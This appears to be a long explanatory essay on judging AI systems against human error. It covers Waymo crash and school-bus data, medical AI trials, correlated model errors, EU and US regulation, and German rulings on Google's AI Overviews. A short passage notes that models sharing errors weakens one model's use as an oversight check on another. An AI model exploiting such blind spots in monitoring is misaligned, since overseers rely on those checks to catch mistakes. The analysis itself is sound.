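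Injuries are hard to compare because a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could get hurt, but about half of the driverless cars in Jang's data were empty when they crashed. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes that Jang compared and 66% of the human-driven ones. When the driverless car had a passenger, the share was 44%. Jang concludes that occupancy accounts for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity.

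This finding concerns how bad a crash is once it happens, so it does not cancel 42% of Waymo's advantage. If all of Waymo's cars had been occupied and injury crashes had risen in the same proportion as in Jang's data, the reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 72% instead of 82%. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in its car, and that airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is a good reply because empty seats can't explain a fall in crashes violent enough to set off an airbag.

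*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which Waymo carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety features, so those features explain little of the difference.

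Quartz reports that critics want more evaluations without Waymo's involvement, and that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. An association of American insurers also wants more data before its members price driverless miles differently. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the association asked for loss data on the frequency, severity and causes of crashes and the cost of repairs.

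### Average drivers and careful drivers

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) points out that the human average used in industry comparisons includes bad and drunk drivers. In the comments on a 2022 blog post, *Humans are very reliable agents*, ArthurB wrote that a driverless car should have to match a rested, attentive driver. Douglas_Knight replied that if robots replaced all drivers, the average would be the right standard, since the drunk drivers would be replaced too. But a robotaxi first replaces taxi drivers, who are probably sober. If it is cheaper than a taxi, it may also attract people who would have driven home drunk or tired.

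Waymo says no public data allows a comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of crashes. However, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* mentions a study by Chen and Shladover that included Uber drivers in San Francisco, so the comparison is possible in at least one city. Waymo also cannot calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while paying attention.

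Waymo's injury crash rate is 82% below average, so its cars would be worse than careful drivers only if the missing figure, careful drivers' crash rate, were less than 18% of the average. Suppose people drive 10% of all miles while drunk, tired or distracted, and crash five times as often on those miles. Careful driving would then have 71% of the average crash rate, and Waymo's rate would still be 75% lower than that. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how large the gap between average and careful drivers would have to be to reverse the result.

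### The child in Santa Monica

Waymo did use a careful-driver comparison after one of its cars hit a child. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, gives its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car near a school in Santa Monica and ran into the road in front of that car, where a large SUV was also waiting. An empty Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries.

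Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that a Waymo car hit a child at less than 6 mph and estimates, from the company's own model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph, so the difference could matter greatly to a child.

But the comparison starts when the child came into view, and a careful driver might have slowed down earlier. Five days later, the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into whether the car showed appropriate caution, given that it was near a school at drop-off time with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles around (NHTSA, 2026). The speed limit at that point was 25 mph, though a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. A car needs about half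 as much braking distance at 12 mph as at 17 mph. Waymo's model could therefore be right about reaction time and still leave out the most important decision, which was how fast to drive before the child came into view.

### School buses

In much of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district recorded 19 violations by Waymo's cars and that Atlanta's schools recorded six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

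Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to correct the fault, and said that all of them had received new software by mid-November. Most of the violations happened after that. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and why the violations continued. Waymo says it has not received a school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). The Safety Board is also investigating the Austin cases, and has added an incident from 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

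One of these cases shows how hard it can be to separate human error from machine error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car.

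The five other vehicles suggest that human drivers break this law often, but one scene isn't enough to calculate a rate. A fair comparison would divide violations by the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered. Without those two totals, the 25 recorded violations don't establish whether Waymo's cars are better or worse than people at this task. They do show that a crash rate is incomplete, because it doesn't count a car that illegally passes a bus without hitting anyone.

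### Why 220 million miles cannot settle the fatality rate

Waymo includes deaths in "serious injury or worse" and does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes. It says it has not driven enough miles for such a comparison to be statistically significant, and the arithmetic supports this.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have two or three fatal crashes in 220 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have a 5% to 9% chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance.

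In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. They treated each mile as a trial with a tiny chance of failure, so the rule of three gives the mileage required if there are no fatal crashes. Each fatal crash increases the required mileage.

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.1 per 100 million |
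|---|---|
| 0 | About 270 million |
| 1 | About 430 million |
| 2 | About 570 million |

Waymo's 271 million miles would barely be enough for the test even if its cars had never been in a fatal crash, whoever was at fault. The test also uses a national rate that includes freeways and country roads, and Waymo advises against comparing its city driving with a national average.

A small improvement would be much harder to prove. If driverless cars had a fatality rate 20% below 1.1 per 100 million miles, it would take about 4.9 billion miles to distinguish the difference from chance. At 4 million miles a week, that would take more than 23 years. The serious-crash figures are therefore the best available evidence about deaths, although a fleet could avoid most serious injuries without avoiding as large a share of fatal crashes.

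### Medical comparisons

A randomised trial avoids many of these difficulties, because its control group receives whatever patients would have had without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists read one group's scans with AI support, while two radiologists read each of the other group's scans without AI, which is the usual practice in Sweden.

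Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. The share missed fell by about a quarter, from 26.2% to 19.5%. Finding more cancers at screening helps most if fewer appear later. Cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. The trial tested radiologists working with AI, so it does not show how well the AI system would perform alone.

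Like NOHARM, in which leading models outscored physicians, other medical studies compare AI with doctors on written cases. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians and five language models decided whether patients could look after themselves at home, should see a clinician in person, or needed a test or referral. GPT-4o matched the answer key 91.7% of the time, and the physicians matched it 90.5% of the time.

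The answer key was the majority vote of three physicians, and nobody checked it against what happened to the patients. If each physician was scored against a vote that included their own, 90.5% would mean that the three disagreed on about 28% of the decisions. A model can beat the average physician on this measure by agreeing with the majority more often, without being right about the patients more often.

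The models also made different mistakes from the physicians, and most recommended unnecessary care more often. If a chatbot is widely used, this could add a lot to clinics' work. For example, if 10 million people a month asked it for this kind of advice and it wrongly sent an extra 2% of them to a clinic, clinics would have 200,000 more unnecessary visits a month.

Gourabathina and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the cases to change the patient's gender or tone. When the patient's description became more emotional or colloquial, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points. To check whether the rewriting had changed the medical facts, the researchers looked only at cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points on average across all the rewrites, and DeepSeek-R1-32B's fell by 14.2, while the physicians' accuracy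 hardly changed. All five models are well behind the current ones, so the size of these effects may be out of date. The result still shows that two groups with equal scores on tidy cases can differ on cases written the way real patients write.

Doctors make many mistakes in ordinary practice too. Singh, Meyer and Thomas (2014), in *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care*, estimated that about 5% of American adults in outpatient care, or 12 million people a year, experience a diagnostic error. Newman-Toker and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic errors in the USA*, estimated that doctors miss or misdiagnose about 11% of cases of dangerous diseases. They estimated that 795,000 people a year die or are permanently disabled as a result, with a plausible range from about 600,000 to a million.

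Neither percentage can serve directly as a baseline for a chatbot. The first covers all adults in outpatient care and the second covers only patients with dangerous diseases, while many chatbot users are not ill. But the estimates do show that doctors make errors, which a critic ignores by quoting only a chatbot's error rate.

### The missing comparison for search

No study has shown whether people end up better informed with AI Overviews than without them. Oumi did not test ordinary search results. Agarwal and Sen compared people who searched with and without Overviews, but recorded clicks instead of what people learned.

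A 9% error rate could be better or worse than what people would get from the ordinary links alone. Someone who has only the links may read a better source, pick a worse one, or give up. The 9% rate would be an improvement if people using the links got 12% of answers wrong and never found another 10%, but it would be worse if they got 4% wrong and found almost all the rest.

Researchers could repeat Agarwal and Sen's experiment and ask participants factual questions about subjects they had just searched for. They would need to record correct answers, wrong answers and "don't know" separately, because someone who knows they have not found the answer can keep looking. To detect a rise in correct answers from 85% to 88%, the study would need about 2,000 answers from each group, and more if each participant answered several questions.

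### Correlated errors

Two sources with the same error rate can carry different risks. Suppose a million people ask the same question, each asks a different adviser, and each adviser has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. Between 9,700 and 10,300 people will almost certainly get a wrong answer. If they all instead ask one AI system that has the same error rate and gives everyone the same answer, there is a 99% chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 1% chance that all of them do.

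The expected number of errors is 10,000 in both cases, but the difference between the cases matters when harm grows faster than the number of people affected. A poison helpline might cope with 10,000 extra calls over a year but not with a million in a day. **Correlated errors**, which many people encounter at once because they use the same system, also make it harder to notice a mistake by comparing answers. Two friends who ask the same chatbot may take their matching wrong answers as confirmation.

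Every Waymo car running the affected software shared the school-bus fault. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* traces it to software used from 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November. Two recalls in 2026 concerned other shared faults. NHTSA says that with one, cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, and with the other, they might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways, so a freeway crash would not have changed its figures.

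A company can also correct a shared fault everywhere at once. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that all the affected cars had received the school-bus update. Nobody could retrain 3,000 human drivers so quickly. But if a central fix is inadequate, every car still has the fault. The violations after November 2025 suggest that this may have happened.

Using several AI systems reduces errors less than it would if their mistakes were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors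 even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

A second model is less useful as a check on the first if the two tend to be wrong on the same questions. If two models are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on one question in 400. If the second model is instead wrong half the time when the first one is, both are wrong on one question in 40.

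People's errors are also correlated. Doctors learn from the same textbooks, and drivers misread the same confusing junction. Chatbots give different answers when questions are worded differently, which somewhat reduces the correlation among their errors. The difference is therefore one of degree, and researchers would have to measure the correlation in both people and models.

### New victims and new kinds of failure

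An AI system that is safer than the average person can still harm people who would otherwise have been safe. Suppose human drivers would injure 100 people on certain streets and driverless cars would injure 18. Some of those 18 may be people whom human drivers would also have injured, but others may be new victims, such as a person hit because a car misread a situation that any human driver would have understood. If ten are new victims, replacing human drivers prevents injuries to 92 people and causes injuries to ten others.

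Commenters on alyssavance's post made a similar point about kinds of failure. One, dadadarren, argued that everyday jobs have developed around human mistakes, so replacing people with AI without changing the job would cause problems. Jang's data support the idea that driverless crashes differ in kind from human ones. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones (0.19 to 0.56 times as large), as did crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path (0.23 to 0.46 times). Other types together must therefore make up a larger share, but Jang's study compares only the mix of crash types, so a larger share does not mean more crashes of that type per mile.

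Defenders of driverless cars reply that keeping human drivers also harms people, but this harm is harder to see because nobody can name the people a safer car would have spared. The head of GHSA, an association of state road-safety offices, complained in a statement on the IIHS study (*New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*) that people expect driverless cars "to be flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" with many deaths. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

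The reply is strong where the reduction is large and every group benefits. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists, so making passengers safer does not seem to have put people outside the car at greater risk. The reply is weaker for the chatbot in the invented example, which doubled the errors for people who would otherwise have seen a doctor. The company could keep most of the benefit by sending those people to their doctor, but it would first have to identify them.

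## What laws, regulators and courts count

A comparison with human error can help a regulator decide whether an AI system is safe enough to use, but few laws require one. Some laws require companies to state an error rate, some apply only to services with at least a certain number of users, and some provide for reports of individual incidents. Courts usually consider one error and the person it harmed. A wrong AI Overview can therefore be grounds for an injunction under one law even if it is irrelevant under another.

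### Error rates in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Article 15 requires these systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" but sets no minimum figure. Providers must declare the level and the metric behind it in the instructions for use. The technical standards that are supposed to supply the detail are late.

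Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe circumstances that could reduce accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups. This helps prevent a good average from hiding a bad result for a minority. But neither article requires an error count. If two hiring tools each misjudge 2% of applicants, their providers can make the same declaration, even if one tool screens 10,000 people a year and the other 5 million.

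The number of people affected matters earlier, when the European Commission decides whether to add a new use of AI to the high-risk list. Under Article 7, it must consider how widely people use such systems and whether the harm could affect many of them. General search summaries are not on the list, so Article 15 does not oblige Google to declare how often its Overviews are wrong.

The accuracy duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in July 2026 because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. The new date is 2 December 2027, as Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028.

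Providers of high-risk systems will also have to monitor how their systems perform after release, which could produce error rates from real use. The Commission was going to impose a binding template for the monitoring plans. It now has to issue only guidance, with a template, by 2 September 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Providers will probably have more freedom to choose units and denominators, which would make their figures harder to compare.

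The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines, already requires companies that use automated content moderation to publish its error rate. Under Article 15, they must report indicators of the moderation's accuracy and its "possible rate of error" at least once a year. The largest services must break the accuracy figures down by language.

That article does not specify the denominator for the error rate. Suppose a platform's software removes 1 million posts, users appeal 50,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 20,000. The error rate is 2% if the denominator is removals and 40% if it is appeals. An audit of a random sample might find a third figure, since many people never appeal. The duty also covers only moderation, so a company must report how often its software wrongly removes posts, but not how often its AI gives wrong answers.

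### A ban that depends on likelihood

On 2 December 2026 the AI Act began to prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Act does not ban every system that has ever produced such an image, and it does not set a maximum rate.

If a provider did not design its system for this purpose, the ban applies only when such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Union's preamble treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the images. One image in a million attempts would probably not break the rule, while one in every ten very likely would. Regulators and courts will have to decide what counts as a sufficient reduction between those rates.

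### Thresholds based on the number of users

The Digital Services Act imposes its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Once the Commission designates such a service, its owner must assess the "systemic risks" it creates, reduce them and pay for an independent audit every year. The assessment must consider both the severity and the probability of harm, so error rates become relevant after a service has qualified by its number of users.

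A threshold based on user numbers is easy to check, but it can result in extra duties for the less harmful of two services. Suppose one chatbot has 46 million users, just above the threshold, and seriously harms one in 10,000 of them, while another has 44 million, just below it, and seriously harms one in 100. Only the first faces the extra duties, although it harms 4,600 people and the second harms 440,000.

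The Commission designated Google Search in April 2023, so AI Overviews appear inside a service already subject to these duties. Stand-alone chatbots are harder to classify because the Act was written for platforms and search engines. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120.4 million average monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, more than two and a half times the threshold. That figure excludes people who used ChatGPT without searching the web. At the end of 2025 the Commission was still assessing ChatGPT and had not designated any stand-alone chatbot.

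The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act prepare for such a designation. They give the Commission the powers of a market regulator over AI systems embedded in a very large platform or search engine, or that themselves qualify as one. The stated reason is the "reach, impact and potential to cause complex and large societal harms" of these services. The risk assessment and audit under the Digital Services Act will be the starting point for these systems, but the Commission's AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act.

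The AI Act also uses reach to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose developers must test them and reduce the risks. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, however many users it has. The Commission can add other models after considering the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of registered end users. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

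These user counts are not interchangeable. Someone who opened an account two years ago and never returned is a registered user but not a monthly one, and someone who used a chatbot this month without an account counts only as a monthly user.

### Incident reports

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report every "serious incident" to the authorities in the country where it happened. The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers must normally report within 15 days of learning of an incident, but the limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

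This duty does not depend on the system's error rate. A provider must report a death whether the system fails once in 100 uses or once in 100 million.

Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date, which applies to Article 73. However, the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed to December 2027 and August 2028, so the Article 73 duty probably has little practical effect until then. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had a separate duty to record and report serious incidents since 2 August 2025.

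American regulators have more experience with incident counts. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving driverless cars and certain driver-assistance systems. Under the June 2025 version of the order, a company has five days to report a driverless-car crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag. Companies report less serious crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

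The order does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drove, so the totals cannot show whose cars are safer. A company with 30 crashes in 5 million miles has four times the crash rate of one with 150 crashes in 100 million miles, even though its total is lower.

NHTSA warns that it has not adjusted the data for the number of vehicles or the miles they travelled, and that people should not use the totals to compare companies. It also cautions that reports can be incomplete or unverified, and that several companies may report the same crash. A carmaker whose vehicles automatically send it data will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customers' complaints, so better monitoring can make a company look more dangerous. Waymo's crash rate can be calculated only because the company also publishes its mileage.

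The reports are still useful for finding faults, which is their main purpose. If three cars from one company hit the same kind of barrier, investigators can ask what the crashes have in common without knowing the mileage. Three crashes in 100 million miles would barely change the company's crash rate.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

German courts have judged AI errors one statement at a time. The leading case is a judgment of 28 May 2026 by LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts.

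A Munich publishing group and one of its companies complained about two Overviews that appeared in January. Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the name of the group's online shop. The Overview for that search began with "Yes" and said the business was known for dubious practices. It linked the group to unrelated companies, accused it of luring customers into subscriptions, and advised readers what to do. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about a different business, which did not mention the publishers.

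The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. The lawyers filled it in, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. By then the Overview had changed and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

Google argued that it was only displaying information from other websites, and so should be liable only if it ignored notice of an obvious violation. German courts apply this rule to ordinary search results, because a search engine cannot be expected to check the whole web and people need search engines to use the web.

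The court rejected the comparison. The Overview had its own wording and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google had introduced the AI and was the only one able to influence its algorithms. Google could also check an Overview against its source pages without contacting their authors. People can also use the web without Overviews. The court concluded that the text was Google's own statement and that the legal protections for search engines and hosting services did not apply.

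It was also concerned that if Google was not responsible, nobody would be, because the publishers could not have sued the linked websites over a claim they never made.

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, a comment for Oxford's law faculty, Vetrugno (2026) calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" and the theory of liability the unusual part.

The court refused to ban a claim that the publishers worked with a debt-collection firm, because the claim did not damage their reputation enough to put the burden of proof on Google, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. Google must pay 80% of the court costs and can be fined up to €250,000 for each breach of the injunction.

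The injunction is an interim measure. In June, Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that the ruling was not final and that Google would appeal.

### Later rulings in Germany

On 24 September 2026 the regional court in Aachen applied the Munich reasoning to Google's AI Mode. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case. A doctor who had been a professor at a university hospital learned on 28 August that AI Mode attributed another professor's criminal conviction to him, along with a suspension and several employment disputes. He complained to Google the same day, but Google declined to act, even after a lawyer's letter in September.

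The court prohibited three versions of the text. It noted that Google could easily have checked the claims, and would have discovered they were false if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. The court also relied on Google's knowledge of the problem, so the order does not settle whether Google would have been liable without a complaint. The Munich court considered whether a duty to check arises only after a complaint, but did not have to decide because the publishers had complained.

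A Berlin court took a different view of AI-written text four days after the Munich judgment (LG Berlin II, 2026). A perfume company had objected that Overviews and AI Mode named cheap imitations of its brands and linked to the sellers. The court refused an injunction, finding that Google had not used the trade marks in its own commercial communication and had only created the technical conditions for showing other companies' content.

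*When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a comparison of the two cases by the law firm SKW Schwarz, argues that they do not necessarily conflict. The Berlin texts stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to a source, while the Munich texts added claims of their own. The legal questions also differed, because the perfume company's case was about trade marks and did not depend on a false statement.

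Competition law may also allow claims over AI errors. According to heise's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, the regional court in Frankfurt accepted that errors in AI answers could, under certain conditions, count as an obstacle to competition. Such a claim would depend partly on Google's market power, so the company's size would matter, unlike in Munich.

### Why a low error rate was no defence

The Munich court had to decide whether particular statements about two companies were unlawful, and the accuracy of Google's Overviews about other subjects was not evidence either way. After the ruling, a Google spokesperson told reporters that the company invests heavily so that "the vast majority of answers provide accurate information". That may be true, but it does not answer the publishers' complaint, just as a newspaper that falsely calls someone a fraudster cannot defend itself by pointing to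 10,000 accurate articles.

Whether an error rate is relevant also depends on the type of claim. Under the German rule that the publishers used, a court can order someone to stop a violation without finding that they were careless. A low error rate could suggest that Google had taken care, but the court did not need to decide whether it had.

An overall error rate is also a poor guide to how errors affect the person who sues. For this publisher, the relevant rate was the one on searches for its own name. Even if only one Overview in a million defamed anyone, a large share of the people who searched for the publisher and accepted Google's suggestion might have seen the false claim.

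Google argued that readers could check the links and knew they should not trust AI blindly. The court answered that being able to disprove a statement does not usually remove liability for it, and compared the Overview to a front-page headline that many people read without opening the newspaper. It added that an Overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Agarwal and Sen's browsing data support the court, since most people who saw an Overview did not go on to another website.

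The court also rejected the changed text as a solution. Google generates a new Overview for each search and, by its own account, could not rule out that the false claims would return. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 searches without the false claims to show that they appear less than once in 1,000 searches, and an injunction does not permit even that rate. Google's efforts could still affect whether it is later fined, because German courts fine a company for breaching an injunction only if it was at fault.

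### Where an error rate could matter in court

American defamation law usually requires some fault, so a company's general record matters more. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely claimed he had embezzled money. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because ChatGPT warned users about mistakes and the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. The court also found no proof of negligence and considered OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors. The Munich court gave almost no weight to similar arguments.

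In negligence cases, American lawyers often use a rule that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A precaution is required if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

One precaution can prevent harm to all the users of a widely used product, so the expected loss should be added up across all the uses the precaution would make safer. Suppose one answer in 10 million causes a $20,000 loss, and a $5 million improvement would prevent every such error.

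| | Small company | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a year | 10 million | 10 billion |
| Error rate | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Expected harmful errors a year | 1 | 1,000 |
| Expected loss a year | $20,000 | $20 million |
| Cost of preventing it | $5 million | $5 million |

Although the two companies have the same error rate, the improvement is worth making only for the large one. A low rate is therefore a weaker excuse for a company with more users. Courts rarely do this calculation with real figures, and the losses from most AI errors are hard to price. Still, the reasoning shows why a negligence case may need both the rate and the exposure.

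In most American states, the maker of a product with a manufacturing defect, such as a bottle that left the factory cracked, is liable however rare the defect is and however careful the maker was. For a design defect, courts commonly ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Evidence that another version of a chatbot gave dangerous advice half as often, at little extra cost, would help a claimant.

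The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that people who allege harm to their mental health from chatbots have mainly used product-liability theories. It also describes AB 316, a 2025 California law that stops companies from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm" but still lets them present evidence about what caused the harm and whether it was foreseeable. An error rate could help either side argue about foreseeability. A company might argue that a failure seen once in a billion conversations was unforeseeable, and the claimant might reply that a company with several billion conversations a month should have expected it.

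### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Axios reported later that month that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The demands do not mean that either company has broken the law.

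The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, and unfairness and deception involve different figures. A practice can be unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In a 1980 policy statement, the agency said that a small harm to many people or a significant risk of concrete harm can be substantial. An error count could therefore support an unfairness case even if each user lost very little, though the company could respond by pointing to the benefits to everyone else.

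Deception depends on what a company told its customers. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency said the detector was only 53% accurate on general content in independent testing. Workado would have been in a much stronger position if it had advertised a lower accuracy, even with the same error rate.

### What each approach finds and encourages

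| What the authority looks at | What it finds | What it misses | What companies have a reason to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared error rate | Systems that perform worse than similar ones | The number of people harmed, and failures outside the test | Improve accuracy, or choose an easier test or denominator |
| Number of users | Services whose faults could spread widely | Dangerous services below the threshold | Assess risks once designated, or dispute how to count users |
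| Incident reports | Grave failures and repeated faults | Harm that nobody noticed or linked to the system, and the amount of safe use | Fix recurring faults, or avoid looking for incidents |
| A single unlawful statement | An injury to a particular person or company | People who never learn of the error or cannot afford to sue | Correct errors after complaints, or refuse to answer questions about named people |

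Regulators could easily fix one of these weaknesses by requiring incident reports to include exposure, meaning how much the system was used. NHTSA could require each company to file its monthly mileage with its crash reports, and the EU could require providers to state how often people used a system in the period a report covers. Investigators would still have the details of each case and could also calculate an incident rate. This would not fix underreporting, so regulators would have to check how hard each company looks for incidents before comparing their rates.

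Lawsuits give companies a reason to fix the errors that people complain about, and those may be a small part of the total. The Munich publisher and the Aachen doctor both found the false statements, could prove them false and had lawyers. Google could reduce its legal risk considerably by answering such complaints within a day, without correcting Overviews that contain false statements about people who never find out.

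## What residual error rate could be acceptable

The EU's AI Act will make providers of high-risk systems declare an accuracy level, but it sets no minimum. A regulator who wanted one would have to decide how high the **residual error rate** may be, meaning the error rate that remains after a company has applied all the safeguards it is going to use. Because a system that answers billions of questions will get some of them wrong, a limit of zero would amount to a ban, which could send users to a worse source, and any higher limit would allow some harm.

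### Five ways to set a limit

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 million questions about medicines a year and makes a serious error in one of every 10,000, about as often as a careful pharmacist. It would make 10,000 serious errors a year. Suppose also that each error does $50,000 of harm and that the company could add three safeguards, one after another. All these figures are invented.

| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Errors prevented | Harm prevented | Errors left |
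|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better search of drug references | $20 million | 5,000 | $250 million | 5,000 |
| A second model checks each answer | $300 million | 4,000 | $200 million | 1,000 |
| Pharmacists review risky answers | $450 million | 900 | $45 million | 100 |

The acceptable rate depends on how the regulator sets the limit.

| Method | Highest acceptable rate | Serious errors a year |
|---|---|---|
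| At least as safe as a careful pharmacist | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Greatest net benefit | 1 in 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Reduce errors until the cost grossly exceeds the gain | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Fixed target (here 1 in 1 million) | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| Cap on total harm (here 50 errors a year) | 1 in 2 million | 50 |

The target and the cap are numbers picked for the example, and a regulator could pick looser ones.

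The best argument for a human standard is that someone who switches from a pharmacist to the chatbot is no worse off on average. But the chatbot already meets that standard, so the company could leave out the $20 million safeguard that would prevent 5,000 errors.

A regulator who wants the greatest net benefit would require that safeguard but not the second model, which costs $300 million and prevents $200 million of harm. This method counts everyone the chatbot helps as well as everyone it harms. But it allows grave harm to a few people if enough others gain a little, and the result depends on the price put on each error.

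Safety engineers often keep reducing risk past that point, until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how ALARP distinguishes risks that nothing can justify, risks a company should reduce where practicable, and risks low enough to accept. ALARP requires a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. It would therefore require the second model, which costs 1.5 times what it saves, but probably not the pharmacists, who cost ten times what they save. Because safeguards tend to get cheaper, the standard tightens over time without a new rule. But "grossly" is vague, and the company usually knows the costs better than the regulator does. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new monitoring at OpenAI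 has a computing overhead of about 20%. Outsiders cannot judge whether that is a lot without knowing how much risk the monitoring removes.

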